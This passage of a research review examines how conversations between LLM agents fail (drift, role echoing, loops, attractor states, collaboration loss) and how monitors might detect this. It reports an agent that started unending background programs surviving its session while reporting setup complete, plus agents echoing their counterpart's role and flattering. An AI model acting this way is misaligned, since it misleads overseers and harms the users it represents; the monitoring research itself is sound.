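Even a correct alarm here would predict a communication error, which doesn't always ruin the result. The test is also small and covers only debates, where every agent states an answer in each round. Software pipelines seldom provide such a clear record of each agent's current position.

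### When more discussion makes the answer worse

Agents that agree on an answer can still end up with a worse one if they keep debating. In *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), three agents with different expert personas debated for seven turns. In each turn, every agent could write one message, and a vote then settled the group's current answer. The agents first agreed within two turns in 99% of cases, but they had to keep debating, and many answers got worse.

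The researchers call this problem drift. Let $S_r$ be the score of the group's answer after turn $r$, from 0 for wrong to 1 for correct. The change during that turn is

$$\text{FOCUS}_r = S_r - S_{r-1}.$$

Adding up the changes over several turns cancels the scores in between:

$$\sum_{r=a+1}^{b} \text{FOCUS}_r = S_b - S_a.$$

A debate drifts between turns $a$ and $b$ if this sum is negative, meaning the later answer is worse than the earlier one. It recovers if the score later returns to at least its previous level. The table shows the results for seven of the ten tasks, with Llama 3.1 70B used for all three agents.

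| Task | Debates that drifted | Drifting debates that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 88.6% | 19.8% |
| Translation | 76.3% | 8.5% |
| Summarizing news | 74.6% | 19.0% |
| Following detailed instructions | 20.8% | 44.7% |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 14.9% | 39.4% |
| Algebra word problems | 8.4% | 39.1% |
| Multi-step yes-or-no questions | 6.6% | 18.5% |

Becker and colleagues give the rates as 76% to 89% for generative tasks and 7% to 21% for what they call high-complexity tasks. Summarization, a generative task, falls just below the first range.

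The higher rates don't necessarily mean worse failures. For generative tasks, the score measures how close a text is to a reference answer, and even a tiny drop counts as drift, so a harmless rewording could count too. In a multiple-choice task, a drop means the group abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

Still, after seven turns, 70% of the translations scored lower than after the first turn and only 13% scored higher. Stopping when the agents first agree would probably have prevented much of the decline, but also the improvements.

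In one debate, an agent with the persona of an English instructor made a logical error. The others agreed without questioning it, and the group reached the wrong answer.

### Why the debates drifted

Eight human experts examined excerpts from 170 drifting debates. Each excerpt covered the turn where the score fell and the turn before it, and the experts could give it more than one label.

| Problem | Debates | Share |
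|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress | 60 | 35% |
| Low-quality feedback | 45 | 26% |
| Lack of clarity | 43 | 25% |
| Not complying with the task | 35 | 21% |
| Knowledge gap | 28 | 16% |
| Logical error | 28 | 16% |
| Low-quality engagement | 25 | 15% |
| Language error | 23 | 14% |

Lack of progress includes repeated arguments and circular discussion. It can't lower the score on its own, because the score drops only if the answer changes. Becker and colleagues found that once a conversation became redundant, the agents tended to suggest small changes to an answer they had already agreed on, and some of these changes made the answer worse. The agents seem to have kept contributing because it was their turn.

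The experts looked only at drifting debates. Lack of progress might be just as common in debates that held on to a good answer, so we can't tell from the 35% how useful lack of progress would be as a warning sign. The experts found none of the listed problems in another 29 excerpts. Some of the drops in those excerpts may have been too small for a reader to notice, or may have had causes outside the excerpt.

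### A detector with 91% accuracy and mostly false alarms

The FOCUS measure requires the correct answer, which a live monitor doesn't have. Becker and colleagues therefore built DRIFTJudge, an LLM judge that compares the group's answers from two consecutive turns and decides whether the debate has drifted. It uses the same model as the agents. It had 91% accuracy, 57% recall and 15% precision on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

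DRIFTJudge's accuracy is high only because drift is rare. The published figures imply that drift occurs in about 2% of comparisons, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be about 98% accurate. DRIFTJudge flags 8% of healthy comparisons. A seven-turn debate allows six comparisons, so if the errors were independent, about 39% of healthy debates would set off at least one false alarm ($1 - 0.92^6$). That is slightly higher than the best Reddit forecasters' false positive rate, and DRIFTJudge's recall is lower than theirs.

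DRIFTJudge detects drift only after it has happened. It could help a group return to its earlier answer, but unlike a derailment forecast, it gives no advance warning.

The remedy, DRIFTPolicy, adds a fourth agent at the end of a drifting turn to advise the others on how to improve the discussion. This agent's prompt contains the eight problems in the table above. Becker and colleagues report that DRIFTPolicy mitigated 31% of drift cases, which they attribute to weaker agents. With Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, drifting debates fell from an average of 49 to about 40, or 19%. Regenerating the turn reduced them to about 36.

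These tests used the correct answers to decide when to intervene, so they show what the remedies could do with a perfect detector. Other tests used DRIFTJudge instead. For the much smaller Qwen2 7B, accuracy fell by 3.66 percentage points over seven turns without intervention, but by only 0.08 points with DRIFTJudge and DRIFTPolicy. For Llama, regenerating the flagged turns reduced the loss from 4.65 to 2.59 points.

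A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful if acting on a false alarm does little harm. DRIFTJudge and DRIFTPolicy together added 8.5% to the cost of a debate, much less than having a person check every alarm would.

### Customers that talk like hotel staff

Agents can also lose track of which party they represent. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents negotiate over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like hotel staff and proposed a package itself. The hotel's agent accepted the package without ever correcting the mix-up.

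The researchers define echoing as an agent abandoning its assigned identity and adopting its partner's. They ran more than 2,500 conversations and had GPT-4o label them. The labels matched human reviewers' in 91% of a sample of 150. Overall echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and setting. The next table shows how much the rates varied for four of the models when they played the customer.

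| Customer's model | Echoing rate across the three domains |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% |

Agents playing customers echoed more than those playing sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may emphasize business roles, and models also learn to assist people more than to be assisted. An agent playing a customer would then be in an unfamiliar role, and its partner's messages would resemble the ones it usually writes. Reminders to represent only the customer's interests reduced echoing but did not stop it. Models with step-by-step reasoning echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models without it, and longer reasoning made almost no difference.

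Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that averaged 9.6 turns, so a monitor that detected the first confused message would typically have about two turns before the deal closed. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 seldom echoed, but when they did, they started around the third or fourth turn.

Completion rates wouldn't reveal echoing. About 93% of all conversations ended in a deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those. Every case they counted would be logged as a completed task, even if the customer had paid too much.

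The most effective remedy was to make agents put their role and their message in separate fields of each reply, and to pass only the message to the partner. This cut echoing to 9%, although the researchers tested it only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models. Gemini models, including the one that echoed most, could not combine this format with tools, so the drop from 70% to 9% doesn't describe any single model. Another remedy, reminding agents of their identity every few turns, made the conversations disorderly.

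It is unclear how often echoing happens in pipelines whose agents share a goal. Stepping outside an assigned role accounts for only 1.5% of failures in MAST. In tests of a medical consultation, where doctor and patient want the same outcome, echoing was less common but still occurred in 30% of conversations with the small Llama 3.1 8B. It would be a serious problem if a reviewer agent started to write like the coder, because no agent would be left to check the work.

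### Two models stuck on one phrase

At the extreme, two agents can produce nearly the same text. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B so that each model's output was the other's input. They gave the pair no instructions beyond an opening sentence. One conversation began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended in a list of places the writer liked to go, with the same wording for each.

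Of 50 conversations, 35 became repetitive within 25 turns. A language model continues the text it receives, so a repeated phrase makes another repetition more likely. Each repetition adds to the text the next model receives, and nothing prompts either model to change the subject.

The researchers detected these loops by converting each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two consecutive outputs with embeddings $s_1$ and $s_2$, they calculated the cosine distance

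$$D = 1 - \frac{s_1 \cdot s_2}{\lVert s_1 \rVert \, \lVert s_2 \rVert},$$

which is close to 0 when the outputs mean nearly the same thing. If the distance stayed below a cutoff for three steps in a row, the detector marked the conversation as converged. They chose the cutoff by comparing it with conversations they had labeled by hand, but report no false positive rate or recall.

The 70% rate is weak evidence about current agents because both models were older base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and the experiment cut off each output after 50 tokens (word fragments).

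The detector would need little compute in a pipeline, but it would have to be changed to catch the date-parsing loop. In that loop, the reviewer's rejection alternates with a different message from the coder, so consecutive messages never become very similar. Comparing each message with the same agent's previous one would show that the reviewer keeps sending the same text.

### Where conversations settle

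Instruction-trained models drift towards particular styles of conversation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) borrowed the term "attractor" from dynamical systems, where it means a state that a system approaches from many starting points. They had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it.

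When both agents ran on the same model, their last messages fell in a region of embedding space typical of that model, whatever the topic. The regions overlapped little enough that the models could be told apart. They also appeared when the agents had neutral roles, so the debate format did not create them.

With two different models, each usually moved towards its partner's region. To measure this, Ko and Geiping represented each model's final message by an embedding. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are where models A and B end up when talking to themselves, and $m_A$ is where A ends up when talking to B, the pull on A is

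$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A) \cdot (s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}.$$

A value of 0 means that A did not move toward B, and 1 means that it moved all the way to B. GPT-4.1 nano had the largest average pull, 0.67, and Claude Haiku had the smallest, 0.27. Claude Haiku also led its partners to comment more on the conversation itself, while Qwen 3.5 and two other models led their partners to flatter more.

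An LLM judge scored the tone of the messages from 0 to 1. Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, averaged 0.84 for agreement and 0.03 for rebuttal when debating itself, although one side's job was to oppose the other. Grok 4.1 averaged 0.12 for agreement and had the highest negativity score, 0.31. A monitor with the same tone threshold for every model could flag Grok's normal style while missing a Nemotron debate in which one side had stopped opposing the other.

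Attractors would be a problem in a task that depends on one agent questioning another, but they are not failures in themselves, and these debates had no correct answers to score them against. The best-known attractor is almost entirely friendly. As Ko and Geiping recount, Anthropic found in 2025 that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 often reached a "spiritual bliss" state. In at least 90% of the conversations, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made up largely of symbols.

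### Nine days of productive-sounding messages

Agents can waste resources in a conversation without repeating themselves. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), researchers tried to provoke failures in agents that had email accounts, chat access and their own virtual machines. In one test, they told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

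The instructions produced this loop, so it doesn't show how often agents start one on their own. It also used few tokens, averaging under 300 an hour. But the agents kept finding new things to do, including designing a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. A repetition detector might have missed the exchange because its content kept changing. To identify it as waste, a monitor would have to check whether anyone had asked for a coordination protocol.

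In another test, Ash was asked to watch its files until they stopped changing, and it checked for about three minutes and stopped. But when the task required it to update and monitor the same file, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. The programs kept running after the conversation ended, so a monitor that read only the messages would have recorded a success.

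The researchers designed these tests after a false alarm. Two agents had seemed unable to stop replying to each other, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. A person had in fact been prompting them every few messages. Shapira and colleagues call the owner's response an overreaction. A monitor that couldn't tell human messages from agent messages might have made the same mistake.

### What a rudeness detector would see

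A detector of hostile language would find little to flag in these failures. The closest match is in Becker and colleagues' list of problems, where lack of progress includes "unproductive disagreement" and low-quality feedback includes excessive criticism, though it also includes excessive agreement. Apart from Ko and Geiping's scores for negativity, the studies did not measure rudeness directly, so the absence of hostility is an inference from their definitions and examples.

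A forecaster trained on human arguments could even reassure an operator while a collaboration is failing, since agents that agree too early or trade compliments may often thank each other and soften their claims. The forecaster would correctly predict that no attack is coming, but it would miss the failure.

Treating agreement as a warning wouldn't work either, because nearly all of Becker and colleagues' debates reached agreement within two turns, including those that kept a correct answer to the end. The monitor would have to pick out agreement reached before anyone had checked the evidence. Suppose it could do so perfectly, and the rates that Pitre and colleagues found held where 10% of debates fail. Premature consensus would appear in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes, so only about 28% of the alarms would concern a debate that ended in a wrong answer.

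## Which features of an agent transcript predict failure?

Whether agents are polite doesn't determine whether they succeed, so a monitor needs signs other than tone. A useful sign is more common in failing runs than in successful ones and appears early enough to act on. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that give each agent only part of the information, so they must communicate to succeed.

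### What agents lose by splitting a task

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss with 32 puzzles that one model could usually solve alone. They split each puzzle's facts between two agents. In a maze, each agent saw about half the cells, and in a scheduling task, each knew when half the participants were free. The agents exchanged messages until one ended the conversation or they reached 50 exchanges. A program then scored their answer from 0 to 1.

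The collaboration tax for model $M$ on task $T$ is

$$\text{tax}(M, T) = s_{\text{solo}}(M, T) - s_{\text{pair}}(M, T),$$

where $s_{\text{solo}}$ is the average score of one agent with all the facts, and $s_{\text{pair}}$ is the average score of two copies of the same model with half the facts each. Each average covers 50 runs.

As a control, the researchers gave both halves to a single agent to merge. The table shows average scores for the 11 models they tested.

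| Type of task | One agent, all facts | One agent, both halves | Two agents, half each | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths through mazes and maps | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.322 |
| Questions about networks and family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 0.200 |
| Scheduling, logic and similar puzzles | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 0.129 |

A single agent merged the halves with little trouble, so at least 80% of the drop in score came from having to work as a pair. The weakest models lost about half their solo score. GPT-5 lost much less, scoring 0.99 alone and 0.93 in pairs, and two other models did better in pairs than alone on the scheduling and logic puzzles. The newest models may lose even less.

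Mixed pairs scored closer to pairs of the stronger model. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.35, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.87, and one of each averaged 0.73.

### Four ways a pair can fail

To find out where the conversations went wrong, Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failures without giving it any categories. They grouped the descriptions into 16 themes, then sorted the themes into four problems based on research on grounding, which is how conversation partners establish what they both know and mean.

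| Problem | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded claim | An agent states something that neither agent's information supports | An agent mixed up rows and columns when listing the walls on a street map, and the pair planned a route around walls that did not exist |
| No question | Neither agent asks the other for a specific fact | Two agents took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle, never asked for one, and got 1 of 12 answers right |
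| No combined summary | The agents commit to an answer before listing what they both know | Two agents agreed on the first step through a maze, and one of them then ended the conversation |
| No recomputation | The receiving agent doesn't rework the answer before the conversation ends | An agent proposed a route through a wall on its own map and ended the conversation in the same message |

An LLM judge checked every conversation for the four problems, and all of them were more common in failures than in successes. Two thirds of the failed conversations had at least two. But 13% had none, so even a monitor that detected all four perfectly would miss those failures. The judge's labels agreed well with those of human experts for the first three problems and moderately for missing recomputation. The puzzles had known answers to check claims against, which most pipelines lack.

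In the date-parsing log, the coder assumes that the month comes first. This is an ungrounded claim, since the planner's sample row contradicts it. The log would still pass the question check, which requires only that one agent ask for a specific fact. The coder asked for one in message 4 but never got an answer, so a monitor should also check whether questions are answered.

### Predicting the tax from the conversation

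Sun and colleagues then tested whether simpler features of the conversations could predict the tax. These included message length, the pace of turns, how often the agents used words of agreement or disagreement, and how much of its own information each agent revealed. They used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, to predict the tax as a share of the solo score, and tested the model on tasks it had not been fitted to.

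Its $R^2$ on these tasks was 0.475, where

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

The squared error of the predicted losses was 47.5% lower than that from always guessing the average loss ($R^2 = 0.475$). The rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 would mean that the predictions put all the cases in the right order. A version fitted only to pairs of identical models also worked for mixed pairs, with an $R^2$ of 0.41.

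The regression does well on unfamiliar tasks, but it is not yet a live forecast. Its inputs include the model's identity and the task type, and the largest positive coefficients belong to the weakest models. Some of its accuracy therefore comes from weak models losing more, which an operator would know without reading any messages. When the researchers held out a whole model instead of a task, the predictions still ranked the cases well but got the size of the loss wrong. As with Dubey's monitor, an operator would have to recalibrate for each new model.

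The regression also uses features calculated from complete conversations. A live monitor would have to calculate them after each message, and their early values may be much less informative. The regression predicts a model's average loss on a task over 50 runs, whereas a monitor has to judge one run at a time.

### A warning sign is not always the thing to fix

The researchers also tried to prevent the four problems by adding an instruction for each to the agents' prompts. Agents had to cite a source for every figure, ask their partner a specific question early on, list the combined facts before proposing an answer, and show a recomputation before ending the conversation. Together, these instructions reduced the tax by 38% (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%).

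Leaving out the recomputation instruction reduced the recovery to 10%, and leaving out the question instruction reduced it to 18%. Without the summary instruction, the agents recovered 36%. The intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain. In the regression, a missing summary was the strongest single predictor of the tax, yet requiring one made almost no difference. Missing recomputation added nothing to the predictions once the regression included the summary label, but it seems to have been the most important problem to fix.

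The instructions also led the agents to take fewer turns, 15.9 instead of 18.2, but write 43% more text. A monitor that used message length would need a new threshold after a change like this.

### Grice's maxims among agents

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in a cooperative conversation expect each other to follow four maxims:

- **Quality:** say only what you believe to be true.
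- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Quantity:** give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
- **Manner:** be clear and avoid ambiguity.

Researchers already use these maxims to assess human discussions, according to the survey *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (2025). *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tested whether breaking the maxims predicts failure among agents. Three "directors" each saw one side of a toy-block structure and instructed a builder, the only agent that could place or remove blocks. Some games started with the structure partly built.

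A builder that could see all three sides itself raised the completed share of the structure by 62 to 64 percentage points in 20 turns. When directors gave the instructions and everyone could still see everything, the gain fell to between 10 and 16 points. With the standard prompt, the gain was 6 to 8 points when each director saw only its own side.

The researchers treat a message as a set of stated facts, $U$. If $D$ is what the speaker knows and $W$ is what everyone already knows, a fully usable message contains only facts from $D$, includes at least one that is not in $W$, and satisfies

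$$\frac{|U \cap D|}{|U \cup (D \setminus W)|} = 1.$$

The ratio falls below 1 if the speaker leaves something out, adds something false or writes an ambiguous message. Suppose the reviewer in the date-parsing log knows three things: the dates are wrong, order 1182 is missing from the output, and the supplier writes the day first. In message 3, the reviewer states only that the dates are wrong, so the ratio is 1/3. Message 5 has the same ratio and contains nothing new to the coder.

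The table shows how breaking each maxim affected the builder's moves. A move counts as successful if the builder could legally make it, even if it placed the wrong block.

| Maxim | How the researchers measured a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | The director got a block's color, size or layer wrong | Fewer successful moves, but only a tiny correlation (0.06 to 0.07) with how correct each move was |
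| Relation | The builder followed a director whose side was already complete | Success fell from 73% to 48% with GPT-4.1 mini as the builder, and from 82% to 65% with GPT-5.4 mini |
| Quantity | The director wrote a long message | Almost no correlation with success or correctness across all directors |
| Manner | The director gave two instructions at once | Practically no effect |

VanderHoeven and colleagues rank breaches of Grice's maxim of quality as the most damaging, followed by breaches of relation, quantity and manner. They rank them by statistical significance, but irrelevant instructions had the clearest effect in size.

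Length and the number of instructions are easy to measure from text alone, but they predicted almost nothing here. Measuring quality and relation required knowing what each director saw and which parts of the structure were complete. A pipeline monitor could check some claims similarly if it had access to the agents' prompts and files.

### Ignored feedback and conversations that run long

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) looked for errors in both successful and failed runs. Pairs of GPT-4o agents attempted four kinds of puzzle in 400 runs of up to 30 turns each, and succeeded in 60.5% of them.

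In one puzzle, an agent had to reproduce a sequence of symbols that only its partner could see. It submitted a sequence, learned that two symbols were wrong, tried another, and then submitted the first sequence again. An LLM judge found ignored feedback of this sort in 78.5% of failures and 21.5% of successes. Used as an alarm, ignored feedback would have similar recall to the best Reddit forecaster and a lower false positive rate.

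However, the judge read whole conversations, so hindsight may have inflated the gap, as in Pitre and colleagues' debates. Every failed conversation also ran to the 30-turn limit, so the agents had more chances to ignore feedback. But length can't explain every difference, because verification errors, such as declaring success too early, were more common in successful conversations (89.3%) than in failed ones (70.3%).

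A monitor could use conversation length as a live signal of failure. Pairs still working at turn 12 eventually succeeded 37% of the time, and those still working at turn 20 succeeded 19% of the time. By these figures, an alarm for every conversation still running at turn 12 would have a false positive rate of about 38%, and one at turn 20 about 15%. Neither alarm would miss a failure, but only because pairs in this experiment failed by running out of turns.

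More than half of the false alarms at turn 12 would probably come from one puzzle, in which an agent guided its partner across a map. Successful pairs took a median of 19 turns to solve it, compared with 4 for the fastest puzzle. A time limit should therefore depend on the task.

Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical about linguistic cues. In *MT-PingEval*, they tested five models on cooperative games with private information and found that no single linguistic feature explained the failures. A measure that rewarded informative words and penalized repetition did not track success. Step-by-step reasoning improved results in some games but made conversations less coherent.

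Agents were often right to change their minds. In one task, two agents saw different positions from the same chess game and had to work out which came first. When Gemini 2.5 agents accepted a partner's early suggestion, it was correct 90% of the time for the Flash model and 95% for Pro, compared with 83% and 91% for their answers overall. Apologies were less informative. One agent said it had misspoken about a bishop, then repeated the same claim.

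### When human cues point the other way

Sentences that start with "you" are a warning sign on Wikipedia, but in teams with a shared task, addressing teammates directly can be a good sign. *My Team Will Go On* (2020) found more second-person pronouns in teams with above-median viability (the capacity to keep working together). Even dismissing a teammate was more common in those teams. In *Empathosphere* (2021), teams that did a perspective-taking exercise also used more second-person pronouns, and members described the discussion as respectful.

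*What Affects Team Behavior?* (2021) suggests that "you" in software teams may simply show that people rely on each other or delegate work. A planner agent delegates constantly. The date-parsing log contains "you" four times, three of them in "thank you".

Direct questions are another warning sign on Wikipedia, but agent pairs that ask none are more likely to fail. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. Each puts the chance of a match at 50%. They learn nothing if they exchange only these estimates, but a single question about the connector type would settle whether the two match. A forecaster trained on human quarrels could therefore treat that question as a sign of trouble, even though it is the most useful message in the run.

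Stalling is common in human teams too. *Conversational Markers of Constructive Discussions* (Niculae and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2016) found that over 30% of the discussions in its experiments were unproductive. Progress may be easier to measure from a team's work than from its conversation. *When confidence and competence collide* (2017) studied a team game and tracked how players moved a shared marker, because these moves were less noisy than ideas extracted from text.

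Word overlap also needs a baseline measured on agents. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) counted 104 shared expressions per agent pair and 17 per human pair in a game where players describe and identify objects. Some of the difference comes from verbosity, since the agents wrote about 59 tokens per turn and the people wrote 7.

The next table compares six signals that a monitor could calculate after each message.

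| Signal | How to compute it | Human data | Agent data | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusatory second-person language | Count sentences that start with "you" or blame the recipient, leaving out "thank you" | Mixed: more common before attacks in *Conversations Gone Awry*, but "you" is also more common in viable teams in *My Team Will Go On* | Indirect: tone was a poor predictor of results in Keluskar and colleagues' coding teams | Delegation or blunt but useful criticism |
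| Questions asked | Count requests for a specific fact and check whether the next reply answers them | Direct questions are more common before attacks | Failed pairs ask less often, as Sun and colleagues found | The partner has already volunteered the facts |
| Uptake of the partner's facts | Check whether an agent uses the values, errors or corrections it received | Indirect: engaging directly with teammates goes with viability | Ignored feedback in 78.5% of failures and 21.5% of successes in Hernandez and Wilson | The agent uses a fact in its code without mentioning it |
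| Repetition between turns | Divide the words shared by an agent's last two messages by all distinct words in them | Only examples, such as the repeated requests in the Belgian dispute | Mixed: agents resubmit rejected answers, but a measure that penalized repetition did not track success in Eisenstein and colleagues | Fixed report templates and verbose models |
| Unexplained changes of position | Compare an agent's current and previous answers, and look for new evidence between them | Weak: people more often cling to their own view | Mixed: agents sometimes drop a correct view, but most suggestions they accept are right | The agent checked something without reporting it |
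| Progress on the task | Score the work after each turn and average the recent changes | Marker moves show how a team's decision develops | Pairs still working after many turns usually fail | A slow task, or research before the first result |

### Three signals on the date-parsing log

Suppose a monitor on the date-parsing log raises an alarm when the word overlap between the reviewer's current and previous messages exceeds 0.5, when two questions have gone unanswered, or when two revisions in a row still fail on the planner's sample row. These thresholds are illustrative, since error rates can't be estimated from one invented log.

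If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in two messages, their overlap is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Messages 7 and 10 share nine words: "thank", "you", "the", "still", "not", "please", "revise", "and" and "resubmit". Together they contain 17 distinct words, so the overlap is 9/17, or 0.53.

| After message | Reviewer's word overlap | Unanswered questions | Sample row correct? | Coder's tests passed |
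|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 1 | No | 12 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 3 (alarm) | No | 12 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 3 | No | 14 |
| 8 | – | 3 | No (alarm) | 17 |
| 10 | 0.53 (alarm) | 3 | No | 17 |

The question rule raises the earliest alarm, at message 5, when the reviewer replies without giving the coder a failing row. With a threshold of one question, the alarm would come at message 3, because nobody told the coder whether to keep a list of skipped rows. That alarm would have been reasonable, since the list would have contained the sample row and exposed the mistake. Counting question marks is easy, but deciding whether a reply answers the question would probably take an LLM judge.

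Word overlap is the slowest signal, even though the reviewer makes the same complaint every time, because the wording alternates between "the dates are not handled correctly" and "the date handling is not correct". A simple word count treats "date" and "dates" as unrelated. If the monitor reduces words to their base forms, the overlaps become 0.69, 0.67 and 1.00, and the alarm comes earlier, at message 5.

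But that change would also make false alarms more likely. Suppose a better reviewer wrote "Row 1182 fails. Please fix it and resubmit" and later "Row 1190 fails. Please fix it and resubmit". These messages share seven of their nine distinct words, an overlap of 0.78 even without reducing words to their base forms. They differ only in the row number, which is the information the coder needs.

Whether the progress rule raises an alarm depends on what the monitor measures. A monitor that counted passing tests would never raise one, because the count keeps rising. If it instead ran each version of the function on the sample row, it would find no progress and raise an alarm at message 8, when the second revision fails. To do this, the monitor would need access to the code as well as the messages.

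A progress rule also has to flag a lack of progress. VanderHoeven and colleagues average the last three changes in their progress score and class a game as improving if the average is above −0.05, which allows for small setbacks. The score for the sample row never changes, so its average change is 0, and the rule would class the date-parsing run as improving throughout.

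## Do derailment methods transfer to new settings and to AI agents?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the most direct experiment, which would apply a forecaster trained on human quarrels to messages between AI agents and compare its alarms with how the runs ended. The evidence on transfer is so far indirect and bears on three different claims.

| Claim | What an operator could reuse | What the operator would still need |
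|---|---|---|
| The trained model transfers | A forecaster fine-tuned on Reddit or Wikipedia | Perhaps a new threshold |
| The training method transfers | The architecture and training procedure | Agent runs with known outcomes |
| Only the framing transfers | The idea of estimating risk after every message, then deciding whether to raise an alarm | A new model, new signals and labeled runs |

Conversation forecasting has already spread beyond online arguments. Tran and colleagues mention forecasts that help therapists anticipate how a session will go and help a support chatbot track progress toward a goal. Kim and colleagues describe their work on alarm decisions as "broadly applicable to other online forecasting tasks", though they tested it only on derailment.

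The training method has transferred to at least one new setting, crisis counseling. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, one of the models in Tran and colleagues' benchmark, on 5,000 counseling conversations, half of which ended with the person rating the counselor as helpful. The model forecast the outcome correctly 73% of the time, slightly better than the best derailment forecasters do on Reddit. A counseling session can go badly without any insults, so the method doesn't depend on hostility. But it needed thousands of conversations labeled with the new outcome.

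### Testing a forecaster on an unfamiliar site

Yuan and colleagues tested whether forecasters transfer between human settings by training each one on Wikipedia, Reddit or GitHub and testing it on the other two without retraining.

A forecaster that has learned how political arguments escalate on Reddit may not recognize the same pattern in a discussion full of code. To reduce this problem, Yuan and colleagues used speech acts, which are the things people do by speaking, such as complaining, apologizing or making a request. People complain in different words on each site, but a model that recognizes complaints can ignore much of the difference. The training works as follows:

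1. A large language model labels each sentence in the training conversations with one or more of 50 speech acts, or with "other". It has to judge the intention as a listener would, so a sarcastic "Yeah, you're right" counts as disagreeing and criticizing.
2. RoBERTa-large converts each comment into an embedding, and a second network adds context from the rest of the conversation.
3. Two prediction heads use the result. One predicts the speech acts in each comment, and the other forecasts derailment. Mistakes by either head adjust the shared networks, so these learn to represent what people are doing as well as which words they use.

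The forecaster needs speech-act labels only for training. In use, it takes just the text, so there is no delay for labeling. Yuan and colleagues built one version that forecasts from the text representation and also learns to predict speech acts as a side task, and another that forecasts from the predicted speech acts.

The next table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks derailing conversations above civil ones across all thresholds. Random ranking scores the same as the base rate. Each result is an average over several training set sizes.

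| Trained on | Tested on | Random | RoBERTa-large | Speech acts as a side task | Forecast from speech acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Reddit | 50.0 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 59.9 |
| Reddit | Wikipedia | 50.0 | 65.9 | 67.1 | 65.3 |
| Wikipedia | GitHub | 23.3 | 41.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Reddit | GitHub | 23.3 | 42.9 | 48.4 | 53.1 |
| GitHub | Wikipedia | 50.0 | 59.1 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| GitHub | Reddit | 50.0 | 56.3 | 57.6 | 56.0 |

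Every model ranked conversations on an unfamiliar site better than chance. Speech acts helped most on GitHub, whose language differs most from the other two sites. The model trained on Wikipedia to forecast from speech acts scored 56.6 on GitHub, almost as high as an ordinary RoBERTa-large trained on GitHub (57.2). The comparison slightly favors the Wikipedia model, because it had up to 2,500 training conversations and the GitHub model had only about 500.

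The thresholds transferred much worse. Yuan and colleagues also measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for derailing and civil conversations at one fixed threshold. Models trained on GitHub scored between 34% and 36% on Reddit. A monitor that gives every conversation the same label scores 33%, so a threshold tuned on GitHub must have given nearly all the Reddit conversations the same label. Even when trained on Wikipedia, no model did much better than random guessing on Reddit. Operators should therefore expect to recalibrate any of these forecasters before trying it on agents.

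All six transfers also used the same label, hostility. Forecasting stalls among agents would change both the kind of conversation and the outcome being predicted, and these results don't cover that combination.

Speech acts could still be useful as an input to a new model for agents. In the date-parsing log, simple word overlap missed much of the reviewer's repetition because the wording alternated. Speech-act labels would probably show all four rejections as a criticism followed by a request. But they would probably show the same pattern for a better reviewer who named a different failing row each time, so a monitor would also need to check whether each message contained new information.

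### What went wrong on GitHub

GitHub is the closest human setting to a pipeline of coding agents. *Toxicity Ahead* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, 2025) compared 159 GitHub threads that turned toxic with 207 that did not. Most of the toxic threads came from discussions that moderators had locked as too heated, off-topic or spam. The civil threads came from the same repositories at about the same time.

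Two of the researchers marked derailment points, the comments where a discussion stopped being productive and turned negative. The first derailment point typically appeared at the fourth comment and the first toxic comment at the eighth. The median gap between the two within a thread was three comments. In 64% of threads the toxic comment came within a day, but in a quarter it took more than a week.

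| Language in the comment | Ordinary comments | Derailment points | First toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" or "your" | 43.9% | 60.7% | 75.5% |
| Negation, such as "not" | 55.3% | 70.2% | 71.1% |
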